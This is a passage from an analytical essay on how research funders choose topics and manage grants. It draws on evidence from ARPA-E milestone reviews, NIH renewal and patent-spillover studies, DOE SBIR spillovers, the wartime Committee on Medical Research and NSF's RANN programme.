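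The Air Force is now moving partway back towards specified topics. According to AFWERX's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026), "focused open" topics will replace the traditional open ones. The Air Force will name a gap in its capabilities and let firms propose different ways to fill it. Howell and colleagues' data on awards end in 2019, so the nearest evidence on this approach comes from the old specified topics that were less narrowly defined.

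## Grant length, milestones and the decision to stop

The Air Force's two kinds of award also differed in length. Whoever picks the topic, a funder has to decide how long to pay, what to ask for along the way and when to stop funding a project. Many funders set milestones, which are results due by a certain date, and may make further funding depend on them. Milestone arrangements differ greatly in how they treat a researcher whose first idea fails.

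### What funders mean by a milestone

A funder can fix the deliverables at the start and pay only on delivery, as NASA has done when buying commercial services. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) favours this method for demonstrating new technology. It explains that applicants propose the milestones themselves and receive no payment for any they miss. It says cooperative agreements, by contrast, suit research and development.

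A funder can also let the grantee and a manager renegotiate milestones as results come in. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which the US Department of Energy runs on the model of DARPA, does this every quarter.

Or the funder can leave the grantee alone until the money runs out and then decide whether to renew. R01 grants and Howard Hughes appointments work roughly this way, though the first Howard Hughes review was lenient in the 1990s.

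Any of these can be combined with a topic chosen by either the funder or the researcher. ARPA-E runs focused programmes on subjects its staff choose, and open calls for technologies that those programmes leave out. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency reviews milestones quarterly after making an award. Half of the successes in one of ARPA-E's own booklets came from the open calls, so a funder can manage projects closely and still let applicants choose the subject. NIH decides on renewals for scientists who chose their own topics, but it could do the same for scientists who answered an RFA. A mathematician could also accept fixed deliverables for a problem that nobody else had thought of.

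### Why a fixed target might discourage exploration

The argument against fixed deliverables assumes, as Manso's model does, that a new method is less likely than the usual one to work at first. If so, a researcher who must show a result by month six has a better chance with the usual method. The argument also assumes that a researcher who misses the target loses something important, such as the rest of the grant, and foresees this when choosing a method. If these assumptions hold, some researchers will stick with the usual method even when the new one would probably achieve more by the end of the grant.

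In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested this reasoning in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing the location, price and recipe. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so anyone who tried it risked earning less at first than they would by following the letter.

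Ederer and Manso randomly assigned 293 people to play a game under one of five pay schemes. Under two of the schemes, the game ended after ten rounds for anyone who had earned less than 800 francs, the game's currency.

| Pay scheme | Choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | At the school in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
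| Half of profits from rounds 11–20 only | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with dismissal for low early profits | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with dismissal and a payoff of 250 francs | 59% | 65% |

The last column leaves out the people who were dismissed. Ignoring early profits encouraged people to explore, but the threat of dismissal removed that gain. A payoff restored part of it. However, its effect on finding the school is no longer statistically clear when everyone is compared at round ten. People on a fixed wage also explored, but they spent less time on each decision and kept poorer records.

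The result depends on the target Ederer and Manso chose. They point out that participants could reach 800 francs without exploring. A requirement to try every location by round ten would probably have had the opposite effect. A funder could likewise ask for honest tests of three approaches by month six, instead of a working device. The deadline would still be rigid, but sticking to a safe approach would no longer be the easiest way to meet it.

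Ederer and Manso designed the game so that exploring was worthwhile, so the experiment shows how people respond to pay but not how often exploring is worthwhile. The participants also had little at stake. Sessions lasted about an hour and paid $24 on average, whereas a scientist who loses a grant may have to dismiss staff. Huang (2025) registered a replication, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States, due to finish in April 2026.

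### Stopping work that has failed

Defenders of milestones reply that money spent on a failed project cannot go to a better one, and that researchers have little reason to volunteer that their project has failed. A milestone sets a date for the funder to check whether the project is working. A funder that can stop a project early can also take more risks at the outset.

ARPA-E is a good case for examining this reply, because its founding law requires programme directors to recommend ending projects that fall short. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) drew on Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney's analysis of internal data. Every quarter, a programme director rates each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover. The directors gave green ratings in 55% of quarters, yellow in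 38% and red in 7%.

About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, but ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 early, or about 6%. Physics Today's *ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* gives an earlier count of 18 of 362. If the agency had automatically ended every project at its first red rating, it would have stopped six or seven times as many. Some of those would have been worth keeping, since about a third of red ratings improved by the next quarter. Nearly all the projects it ended were red at the time.

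The agency mostly uses its reviews to revise project plans. When a team misses a milestone, the programme director tries to find out why and may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. The director may also make later milestones harder if a team meets one easily. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any change is probably higher because edits to existing milestones were often missing from the database. On average, projects gained half a year and $200,000, on top of a typical award of $2.3 million.

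Programme directors serve three-year terms, and 70% of projects changed director at least once, so a director who renegotiates a target with a grantee may leave before the project ends. The National Academies found no sign that a change of director made a project more likely to end early or to finish on a red rating.

It is harder to tell whether directors cut the right projects. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that directors changed budgets and timelines more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money later produced fewer short-term outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This suggests that directors cut weaker projects, though a cut could itself disrupt a team's work. It is also not surprising that the changes match the performance ratings, since the same people decide both.

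Some evidence also supports the claim that early stopping permits bolder choices. Almost half of the projects ARPA-E funded would have been rejected if it had simply followed reviewers' scores. In a separate study of how the agency selects projects, Goldstein and Kearney found that directors favoured proposals on which experts disagreed, without a significant loss in short-term performance. However, Congress had told ARPA-E to look for transformative ideas, so the agency might have made the same choices without the power to stop projects early. The longer-term record is mixed. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, start-ups with ARPA-E funding obtained more patents than comparable firms but were not significantly more successful as businesses. The agency objected that the comparison left out start-ups that grew from university research it had sponsored.

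None of this shows that active revision works better than rigid milestones. No manager could change the rigid threshold in the lemonade experiment, and ARPA-E, which does have managers, has no comparison group with fixed targets. The National Academies noted that a causal study would need a control group and a record of why each milestone changed. The most direct test would be for an agency to randomly assign projects to either a fixed stopping rule or a manager's judgment, then follow the people on both the stopped and the continued projects. Even then, the result might hold only for some kinds of work. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the ARPA model suits mission-oriented research on technologies at an early stage of improvement.

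### What renewal panels penalise

A long grant with no deliverables can still discourage exploration if the researcher expects a cautious panel at the end. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked for such caution in 103,164 funding cycles of R01s and similar NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways from the papers each grant produced, and compared renewal rates after adjusting for the investigator's age, record and past funding, the institution, the review panel and other factors. NIH renewed 45% of the grants overall.

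| Measure of risk | What counts as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Disruption | A paper that later work cites without citing its sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Pairs of keywords new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
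| Standing out | Pairs of keywords absent from the proposals of others funded through the same panel | 4.0 points lower |

Novel grants, whose papers combined keywords that had only recently appeared together anywhere in the literature, were more likely to be renewed, by about as much as risky grants were less likely. So a panel may welcome a new idea but still mark down an investigator who moves away from familiar work. Pivoting carried a similar penalty even when the investigator had proposed the change in the original application and NIH had in effect approved it by funding the grant.

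Azoulay and Greenblatt report correlations and do not claim that risk caused the lower renewal rates. They saw only funded grants, so they could not tell whether an investigator was refused renewal or never applied, though most seem to have applied. They inferred risk from a grant's results, so panels may partly have been reacting to disappointing work. The penalty generally shrinks but does not disappear after controlling for the number of papers and where they appeared. The data exclude grants that produced no papers, and these probably include some of the boldest failures.

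NIH may not be penalising risk too much, since a public agency may have good reason to drop projects that are likely to fail. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the penalty should at least be smaller where a panel knows least, because that is where it can learn the most from an experiment. Instead, the penalty was larger for new investigators on most measures. For the most novel work, it was larger on pivoting and standing out, with no clear difference on the other two measures. This is some evidence that the penalty is too large, but a panel with little other information may reasonably give more weight to a newcomer's bad result than to a famous scientist's.

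Their other evidence is that, among the grants NIH renewed, the riskier ones generally led to papers that patents cited more often. One would expect this if risky grants had to meet a higher standard. But risky work could also do better on average under the same standard, because its results vary more and the grants that pass will include more outstanding ones. The most useful evidence would come from grants that NIH narrowly turned down. In a paper for Brookings (2023), Azoulay urged NIH to study its records of unsuccessful applications and to run randomised trials of ways to reduce the penalty.

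### Would longer grants change what researchers do?

If panels punish risk, one remedy is longer grants, so that researchers face panels less often. HHMI gave a similar reason for lengthening its appointments, saying that stable support lets researchers take more risk. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested the idea by asking 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities what they would do with an unexpected grant. They randomly varied the amount from $100,000 to $2 million and the length from two to ten years. Each professor was given a list of five changes the grant might allow and picked the two most important.

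Overall, 61% of professors chose to expand their current projects, 53% to pursue riskier ones, 36% to work faster, 33% to move into less related work and 17% to improve accuracy. A longer grant made tenured professors more likely to choose riskier projects, but had no such effect on those without tenure, who may have to show results before a long grant ends even if the funder is willing to wait. Longer grants also made speed less of a priority. Professors were more inclined to expand existing projects with larger grants and to take new directions with smaller ones.

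All these effects were small. Changing the size or length of a grant by 15–30% would alter the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors did not value extra time highly. On average, they would give up about $50,000 of a grant for another year to spend the rest, when the median grant at these universities was $300,000 over three years. Myers and Tham conclude that the terms of a grant probably matter more for who applies than for how the winners work.

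Most recipients in the Fast Grants survey said that they would change their research a lot if they could spend all their existing funding freely. Myers and Tham asked about a single extra grant that could already go to any project, so the two results need not conflict. Their survey therefore provides little evidence about the fear of losing a laboratory's main grant, and none about milestones. It also records intentions, and only about 3% of the professors invited completed it, though they resembled the rest in funding and publications. It is still good evidence against expecting much from making a grant a year or two longer when the rest of a researcher's position stays the same.

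### A project that fails in month six

Suppose a team has $600,000 for two years and spends it evenly. Its first approach fails after six months, with $450,000 left. The team has thought of a second approach that would take the remaining 18 months and has a 30% chance of success. If the funder stops the project, it can spend the $450,000 on other work, which would produce 0.2 equally valuable successes on average.

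With fixed deliverables, the team owed a result from the first approach in month six. It has none, so the money stops and the second approach goes untried. The funder can expect 0.20 successes from spending the $450,000 elsewhere. (If it pays only on delivery, the team must also cover the $150,000 it has already spent, which a company might manage but most university laboratories could not.)

With renegotiated targets, the manager asks what the team has learned and replaces the missed milestone with a three-month trial of the second approach, costing $75,000. If the trial always gives the right answer, the project continues 30% of the time, and expected spending is

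*$75,000 + 0.3 × $375,000 = $187,500*.

That leaves an average of $262,500 for other projects, worth about 0.12 successes, on top of the 0.30 from the second approach.

If the only review comes at the end, the team switches to the second approach without asking anyone and spends the whole grant. It has a 30% chance of success, but if the second approach is running late, the panel will see a failed first attempt, a change of direction and few results from either approach. A team that expects this may prefer to spend 18 months salvaging publishable results from the first approach.

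| Arrangement | Expected spending on the project after month six | Expected successes, including other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deliverables | $0 | 0.20 |
| Renegotiated targets, accurate trial | $187,500 | 0.42 |
| Renegotiated targets, trial that rejects half of good approaches | $131,250 | 0.29 |
| Review at the end, team switches | $450,000 | 0.30 |

Fixed deliverables look poor here because the second approach is better than the funder's alternatives. If the second approach's chance of success were below 20%, stopping in month six would be better than letting the team continue. The table also begins after the first approach has failed, so it leaves out any effect of the deadline on what the team chose to try first.

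Active management does best if the manager can judge the trial reliably. If a good second approach is recognised in the trial only half the time, active management does slightly worse than no intervention, even before counting the manager's salary. ARPA-E gets that judgment by hiring programme directors with research doctorates, who can each support roughly 20 projects with help from technical contractors. In this example, a funder without comparable expertise would do better to leave the team alone until the end.

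## Benefits that appear outside the targeted area

Research can produce useful results in fields it did not target, which economists call spillovers. A manager who judges a project by its milestones may therefore miss part of what it achieves. Both sides of the debate over directed funding cite spillovers. If much of the benefit falls in other fields, a funder that names a target makes less progress toward it for its money, but the rest of the money is not wasted as long as somebody values the results.

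Economists used to compare spending on a disease with later progress against the same disease, usually assuming a fixed delay between the two. That method misses the benefit when a cancer grant helps to treat arthritis. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) instead traced documented links from NIH grants to company patents, whatever the disease and however long the delay.

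### From grants to patents

Azoulay and colleagues looked for links between 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and patents issued up to 2012. Scientists acknowledge their grants in the papers they publish, and patents cite papers, so a patent can be traced back to a grant. For example, a heart stent patent that cites a paper from a diabetes grant counts as a result of diabetes funding.

These links show that companies used NIH-funded research, but not whether they would have paid for the same research themselves. Azoulay and colleagues therefore also counted all company patents that cite papers similar to NIH-funded ones, whoever paid for those papers. They measured similarity with the PubMed algorithm that Myers used to compare scientists' work with RFAs. If NIH money merely replaced company money, this wider total would not rise with NIH funding. The wider total also captures less direct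 influence, such as when scientists train on NIH grants and then join a company.

A patent often draws on several research areas, so its credit is split equally among them. A patent linked to five areas counts as a fifth of a patent in each.

### Luck at the funding line

Research areas with more NIH money might produce more patents only because the NIH and companies both favour promising science. To avoid this problem, Azoulay and colleagues looked for differences in funding that came from luck.

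NIH combines scores from different review panels when it decides which applications to fund. Each panel covers a type of science and ranks applications on many diseases. Each institute covers a disease or group of diseases and receives applications from many panels. The institute orders these applications by their rank within their own panel and, with few exceptions, funds them in that order until its budget runs out. Whether an application falls just above or below the funding cutoff therefore depends partly on what else its panel happened to review.

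They illustrate this with two areas that the cancer institute funds, cell signalling and tumour physiology. Each has five of the ten applications nearest the line, with the same average score and the same average rank. By chance alone, each area could expect 2.5 grants. But the institute funds two applications in cell signalling and three in tumour physiology. The windfall is

*actual funding near the line − (applications near the line ÷ 2) × average award*.

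If each grant is worth $2 million, cell signalling has a windfall of −$1 million and tumour physiology has a windfall of +$1 million. In the real data, Azoulay and colleagues used the 25 applications on each side of an institute's funding line, out of the roughly 750 a typical institute receives each year. They also adjusted for the applications' scores and ranks.

Several checks suggest the windfalls were close to random. Among funded grants near the line, those with higher priority did not lead to more papers or patents. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the year before or after, and it was unrelated to how much the area received for applications far from the line.

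Because windfalls pay for applications that scientists have already written, this method cannot measure the effect of a targeted call, in which a funder announces money in advance to draw people into a topic. Azoulay and colleagues also left out RFA grants, so their results are mostly about projects that scientists chose for themselves.

### How many patents, and for which diseases

An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents, or one patent for every two or three grants, according to the published article. The figure is 2.3 in the abstract of the 2015 working paper of the same title by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, and in a later review by Sampat, a coauthor. An early summary, NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), gave 3.1. The published article also reports 2.3, but only for patents that cite NIH-funded papers directly.

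These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate of 2.7, which has a plausible range of about zero to 5.3. A simpler comparison, which adjusts for trends in each disease and each type of science but does not use windfalls, gives a much more precise estimate of 3.2. But this comparison is more open to the objection that NIH put its money into areas that were about to do well.

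Azoulay and colleagues assigned each patent to the institute that had funded the largest share of the papers it cited. An extra $10 million produced 1.4 patents in the funding institute's own area and 2.2 in other areas. These add up to 3.6, more than the estimate of 2.7 for all patents. The average numbers of patents in the two categories also add up to more than the average for all patents, so some patents seem to count in both. Without the windfalls, the estimates are 2.7 patents in the institute's own area and 2.3 elsewhere. The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate that about half of the extra patents are outside the institute's own area.

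Much NIH-funded research is relevant to several diseases. For example, the cancer institute might fund a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps researchers working on ageing or regrowing tissue.

An institute's area is only a rough proxy for a target, though. A lung cancer grant that leads to a leukaemia drug does not count as a spillover, because both diseases fall under the cancer institute, but a lung cancer charity would see it as one. Some institutes, such as NIGMS, have no disease of their own. Politics can also shape an institute's name as much as science does. One congressman, according to a story that Sampat repeats, had asked "Whoever died of microbiology?" before Congress renamed the National Microbiological Institute after allergy and infectious diseases in 1955.

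### Where $100 million goes

Suppose NIH spends an extra $100 million on disease A. At 2.7 patents per $10 million, it can expect 27 patents, at $3.7 million each. If half of them are for disease A, that makes 13.5, at $7.4 million each. If there are 1.4 patents for disease A for every 2.2 for other diseases, only about 10.5 are for disease A, at $9.5 million each. By the same study's estimates, $100 million leads to only about half a patent on an approved drug.

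Directing research money at a target can still be the best way to reach it, even if half the benefit appears elsewhere. The study covers 17 institutes, so suppose there are 17 diseases, money is equally productive in all of them, and the half of the benefit that spills over is spread evenly across the other 16. A dollar directed at one disease would then produce 16 times as much benefit for that disease as a dollar directed at any other.

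| How NIH spends $100 million | Patents for disease A | Patents for other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| All on disease A | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Evenly across 17 diseases | 1.6 | 25.4 |

Although half the benefit goes to other diseases, concentrating the money on disease A produces more than eight times as many patents for it as spreading the money evenly. In practice, spillovers probably go mostly to related diseases, so funding a closely related disease would help disease A more than an even spread would. The example also assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first. The average research area in the study received about $41 million, and $100 million might exhaust an area's good proposals.

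### Energy research with a named target

The NIH grants were only loosely targeted. The US Department of Energy sets more specific topics for its SBIR awards, and Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied how many of the resulting patents were close to those topics.

They compared the wording of each topic with that of patents in about 10,000 technical classes, and sorted the classes by how closely they matched. If the department asks for a giant blue laser, for example, the classes whose patents mention one are closest to its target. Because this method doesn't rely on citations, it can detect inventors who learned from a funded firm without acknowledging it.

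The luck came from state policies that automatically top up a firm's federal award by between 25% and 100%. Six states had such a policy in 2006 and 16 had one in 2017. A technology therefore got extra money if the firms working on it happened to be in one of these states. The comparison would mislead if states had adopted the policy because their local technologies were starting to succeed, but Myers and Lanahan found that the policies were unrelated to movements of small firms or to how much federal SBIR money a state received.

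Lecture slides by Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, set out the results per extra $1 million.

| Patents counted | Extra patents per $1 million | Cost per patent |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.94 | $340,000 |
| Close match to the topic | 1.10 | $908,000 |
| Medium match | 1.17 | $852,000 |
| Low match | 0.67 | $1,496,000 |
| By the firms that won awards | 0.75 | $1,330,000 |

Only 37% of the patents were close to the topic the department wanted, so a patent on that topic cost 2.7 times as much as a patent on any topic. Most of the benefit also went to other inventors. For every patent by a winning firm, there were about three by others, and two-fifths of the extra patents went to foreign firms and inventors. The winners' share of the total value was somewhat higher than their share of the patents, because other patents cited theirs more often. Myers estimates it at between 25% and 50%.

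Targeted funding can produce results that are useful outside the targeted area. For example, the department first paid Subsurface Insights, a company in New Hampshire, to monitor contaminated ground. The company now supplies businesses that store heat in underground water.

The two studies do not show that directed research is more productive. The energy awards produced about 29 patents per $10 million and the NIH grants 2.7, but the energy awards went to small firms developing technology, while most of NIH's money pays for basic research. The NIH study also counted only company patents and divided the credit for each one. The 37% figure does not show whether directed research stays closer to its target or strays further from it, because a class of patents is a much narrower target than a group of diseases.

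### What a patent citation can show

Patents cite papers because applicants are legally required to disclose earlier work that bears on whether the invention is new, even if they learned nothing from it. Counting such citations exaggerates the influence of research. But the counts also miss some influence, because inventors do not have to cite everything they learned from, and a patent will rarely cite the older discoveries behind the papers it does cite. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) notes that the patents for new sickle cell treatments using the gene-editing method CRISPR do not cite the early research by Francisco Mojica that led to the method.

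Citations to papers are still a better guide than citations to other patents, because patent examiners, rather than inventors, add many of the latter. Sampat adds that some researchers trust citations in the body of a patent more than the front-page citations that the NIH patent study used. Myers and Lanahan's work suggests that citations miss many spillovers. According to Myers, a study that relied on citations would have missed about half of the spillovers from the energy awards.

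This could bias the estimated share of benefits outside the target in either direction. If ideas reach distant fields through long chains of papers, citations will miss more of the distant benefits than the close ones. If applicants pad their patents with citations to loosely related papers, some of the apparent spillovers will not be real.

The same problem affects a study of the effects of a smaller NIH. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by about 40%. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health* reports that Congress rejected the cut and passed a small increase in February 2026. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy describes how he, Azoulay, Li and Sampat used reviewers' scores to identify the grants from 1980 to 2007 that NIH would not have funded with 40% less money. They called these grants "at-risk"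 and looked for them in the patents of 557 drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023.

| Link to NIH research | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges an NIH grant | 40 | 7% |
| A patent acknowledges an at-risk grant | 14 | 3% |
| A patent cites an NIH-funded paper | 331 | 59% |
| A patent cites a paper from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |
| At least a quarter of the citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |

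The 51% figure attracted the most attention, but it does not mean that half of these drugs would not exist without the at-risk grants. Drug patents cite many papers, so the chance that at least one came from an at-risk grant is high. If 40% of NIH-funded papers came from at-risk grants and a drug's patents cited four NIH-funded papers at random, the chance of citing at least one at-risk paper would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. The actual share among drugs whose patents cited any NIH-funded paper was 86%.

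The 12% better indicates how many drugs relied heavily on at-risk research, though it could miss a drug that depended on one crucial paper out of fifty. Both figures cover only small-molecule drugs and rely on grant data that stop in 2007. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* explains that the study also cannot account for the careers that a smaller NIH would have cut short.

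The finding most relevant to the choice between directed and open funding is that the researchers saw no sign of lower quality in work linked to at-risk grants. This suggests that reviewers' scores are a limited guide to which research will prove useful, so funders should be cautious about concentrating their money on a few applications. But the study sorted grants by score, not by who chose the topic, so a funder could also apply this lesson to directed research by supporting more of the applications to a targeted call.

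### Do spillovers favour open funding?

People have long used spillovers to argue against organising research by disease. A 1955 government review led by Cyril Long, dean of Yale's medical school, repeated Bush's argument that advances against a disease often come from unrelated work. It recommended taking the grants programme away from NIH, partly out of concern that the disease institutes would hold back basic research. Azoulay and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from their own results, that disease institutes help to raise money but may not reflect how much medical progress depends on ideas from different fields.

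Spillovers would be a reason to favour open funding if open grants produced more of them, or more benefits overall, than targeted grants. Neither study compares the two. The NIH grants were mostly open and the energy awards mostly targeted, and both had large spillovers. Azoulay and colleagues leave to future work whether more or less targeted research has a higher impact. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that NIH's solicited grants were no more or less likely than others to lead to patents.

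Spillovers don't show that direction is harmless, because a badly chosen target can reduce the benefits outside the targeted area as well as those inside it. If a poor choice of topic cuts the yield of $100 million from 27 patents to 14, half of them may still be for other diseases, but those diseases will also get fewer patents than they would have. The share of benefits that falls outside the target probably also depends on how narrow the topic is. A study of how cells divide could help researchers on many diseases, but a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft may have few other uses.

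The more a funder values results outside its target, the less total output it should be willing to give up to direct research toward that target. In the example with 17 diseases, a charity that cares only about disease A would do better to concentrate its money even if naming the target cut total output by 88%. A funder that values a patent for another disease half as much as one for disease A could accept a cut of up to 29%. A government that values patents for all the diseases equally should not accept any cut.

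To estimate the actual cut, researchers could compare patents from RFA grants with patents from open grants that the same institute made in the same years, looking at both the totals and the share outside the institute's area. They would still have to account for differences in who applies.

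## Government programmes built around a national problem: wartime medicine and RANN

The patent studies mostly covered separate grants to separate teams. Governments have also run programmes in which the funder chose a problem, coordinated the research and expected somebody to use the results. Two American programmes of this kind left detailed records. The Committee on Medical Research (CMR) worked on military medicine during the Second World War. In the 1970s, the National Science Foundation tried to apply science to problems such as pollution and energy through a programme called Research Applied to National Needs (RANN).

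### Medicine for an army

For most of history, disease killed more soldiers than battle wounds. President Roosevelt set up the Committee on Medical Research (CMR) in 1941, within Vannevar Bush's wartime research office, to work on disease and other military medical problems. It signed about 590 contracts and spent $21 million (roughly $400 million in 2024 dollars). In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) equate that sum to the cost of about four hours of military operations.

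The armed forces brought problems to CMR, which invited proposals from universities, companies and hospitals. Panels of outside scientists and military officers graded the proposals. Researchers could therefore devise their own projects, as they do under an NIH request for applications. After the award, CMR managed the work much more actively than NIH usually does. It held meetings of investigators, circulated their progress reports, and expanded or ended projects as results came in.

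Scientists already knew that penicillin killed bacteria, but early in the war nobody could make enough to treat a single patient. CMR persuaded companies to join the effort, passed information between them and a government agricultural laboratory, and paid for clinical trials. The War Production Board then helped about 20 firms increase production. By 1944 there was enough for the military, and by 1945 civilians could get it too. CMR also spent heavily on trying to make penicillin synthetically, which it had at first considered the more promising route, but failed. If it had funded only the synthetic route, the army might not have had penicillin in time.

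The malaria programme was less successful. Japan had cut off supplies of quinine, the standard treatment, so researchers identified and synthesised more than 14,000 compounds in search of a substitute. Their main wartime result was showing that an existing drug, Atabrine, was safe and effective. Chloroquine came too late for the war but became an important treatment soon afterwards.

The ratio of deaths from disease to deaths from injury in the American military fell from 1.02 in the First World War to 0.07 in the Second. The fall was not all due to CMR, because the 1918 influenza pandemic had raised the First World War figure.

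### After the war

To estimate the programme's longer-term effects, Gross and Sampat sorted 5.5 million papers from 1930 to 1970 by subject and used difference-in-differences to compare subjects that had CMR contracts with subjects that had none. In simplified form, their model is

*Papers(m, t) = β(t) × CMR(m) + subject(m) + year(t) + error*.

Here *Papers* is on a roughly logarithmic scale, and *CMR* is 1 if subject *m* had a contract. The coefficient *β(t)* is how much the gap changed from 1930 to year *t*.

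Among subjects with few papers before the war, the gap in annual papers between CMR subjects and the others barely changed until 1940. It then widened quickly, and through 1970 the CMR subjects had gained roughly 50–100% relative to the others. Although CMR sought treatments, basic research in these subjects seems to have grown at least as much as clinical research. Well-established subjects were already growing before the war, and their gains had disappeared by 1970.

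Drug categories that CMR had supported also produced one or two more new drugs a year in the 1950s than other categories, and antibiotics do not account for the whole difference. Companies with wartime contracts introduced more drugs than other companies, but this is weaker evidence because the government picked penicillin producers partly for their experience and staff. It chose Pfizer, which then mainly made citric acid, for its skill in fermentation.

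War might have drawn scientists to these subjects even without CMR. To check this, Gross and Sampat looked at the medical problems of the First World War, when the government had no comparable programme, and found little sign of similar growth. The comparison is useful but limited, because medicine in 1918 had no drug like penicillin that had been discovered but not yet mass-produced.

A larger problem for choosing between directed and open funding is that the subjects CMR left out received hardly any federal money during the war, so the study compares a large directed programme with almost no federal programme at all. It cannot show what the same scientists would have done with $21 million for research they chose themselves.

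CMR also worked under conditions that few funders share. The war made speed more important than scientific value, so researchers accepted a degree of coordination that many of them resented and wanted to end in peacetime. The users were known from the start, because the armed forces had supplied the problems and could test treatments on soldiers and then adopt them. The committee could also draw on years of earlier basic research, much of it funded by private foundations. Bush stressed this reliance on earlier research when he argued for funding basic research after the war.

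### How RANN began

Until 1968 the law allowed NSF to support only basic research. Congress then permitted applied research as well, and NSF started a small programme called Interdisciplinary Research Relevant to Problems of Society. Its first grants, in 1970, covered subjects such as lead pollution and fire protection.

In December 1970 George Shultz, President Nixon's budget chief, offered NSF's director, William McElroy, a large budget increase if the agency would spend it on science relevant to national needs. McElroy hastily drew up plans for a bigger programme, as the historian Janet Abbate recounts in *Applied Science as a Political Construct* (2025). RANN began in March 1971. *A Forgotten Model for Purposeful Science*, a sympathetic 2006 essay by Richard Green and Wil Lepkowski in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that Shultz told NSF's board the agency would get no increase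 without RANN.

The best contemporary record is GAO's 1975 audit, *Opportunities for Improved Management of the Research Applied to National Needs*, which Senator Edward Kennedy requested in 1973. It gives these sums, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | RANN total | Earthquake engineering | Solar energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 34.0 | n/a | n/a |
| 1972 | 53.8 | 2.8 | Not listed separately |
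| 1973 | 69.9 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 1974 | 75.1 | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| 1975 (estimate) | 82.7 | 8.0 | 50.0 budgeted, then moved to another agency |

The total for 1975 leaves out $51.4 million for solar and geothermal research, which went to the new Energy Research and Development Administration. Green and Lepkowski put RANN's lifetime spending at almost half a billion dollars.

### Earthquakes, sunlight and the budget

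Congress chose some of RANN's largest research topics. For the 1974 fiscal year, it told RANN to spend at least $25 million on energy and $8 million on earthquake engineering, then limited RANN's share of that year's appropriation to $72 million. The two requirements made up nearly half of that amount. NSF had supported earthquake engineering before RANN began in 1971, but the topic's budget almost tripled between 1972 and 1974.

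Solar energy research grew much faster. In 1972 NSF and NASA brought together about 40 scientists, engineers and others to assess solar energy's potential. They recommended research on heating and cooling buildings, turning plants and other organic material into fuel, and generating electricity. RANN largely followed this plan. The White House budget office made NSF the lead agency for solar research in April 1973, and the oil embargo that October made energy a national emergency.

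The head of RANN's directorate had suggested at most $47 million for energy research in his early estimates for 1975. NSF asked for $35 million, and the budget office raised that to $102.6 million. Congress approved all the money requested for direct energy research but limited the rest of RANN to $50 million. Legislators and the White House evidently much preferred directed research on energy to directed research on cities and social services.

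None of these sums shows what the research achieved. A growing budget is good evidence of a political priority, but little evidence of whether buildings became safer or solar power became cheaper.

### Who chose the projects

Outside advisers wanted RANN to concentrate on a few areas. In 1970 a task force of the National Academy of Engineering suggested starting with perhaps two, and in December 1971 RANN's own advisory committee warned that it might achieve little if it took on too many. By April 1974 its managers were responsible for 37 programmes and subprogrammes, with an average of about $2 million each.

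GAO found that RANN had no formal procedure for choosing its research programmes. About a third came from elsewhere in NSF, and another 14% solely from the interests and experience of RANN's staff. Expert studies shaped others. For its land-use research, RANN paid for a two-week workshop where 46 people drew up 60 topics. The programme manager used about half of them and told GAO that he had ultimately relied heavily on his own judgement. A committee of other federal agencies was supposed to coordinate the work, but some officials who attended complained that RANN presented them with finished plans.

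Within these areas, researchers had more freedom to propose their own projects than RANN's later reputation suggests. Between 1971 and 1974, unsolicited proposals received 1,710 of its 1,829 awards, or 93%. Its most specific calls, which asked for bids on a single defined project, had led to only 15 contracts worth about $3 million by October 1974.

An "unsolicited" proposal was one that did not answer any of these calls, but it still had to fit RANN's aims, and staff often helped to shape it. In GAO's survey, 68% of successful applicants said the programme manager had been helpful in formulating their proposal, compared with 19% of unsuccessful ones, although success may also have made applicants remember their managers more favourably. Most of RANN therefore resembled an NIH programme announcement more than a request for applications.

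### Research in search of a user

GAO praised RANN's staff as highly qualified. Its main criticism was that they did too little to make sure anyone would use the results.

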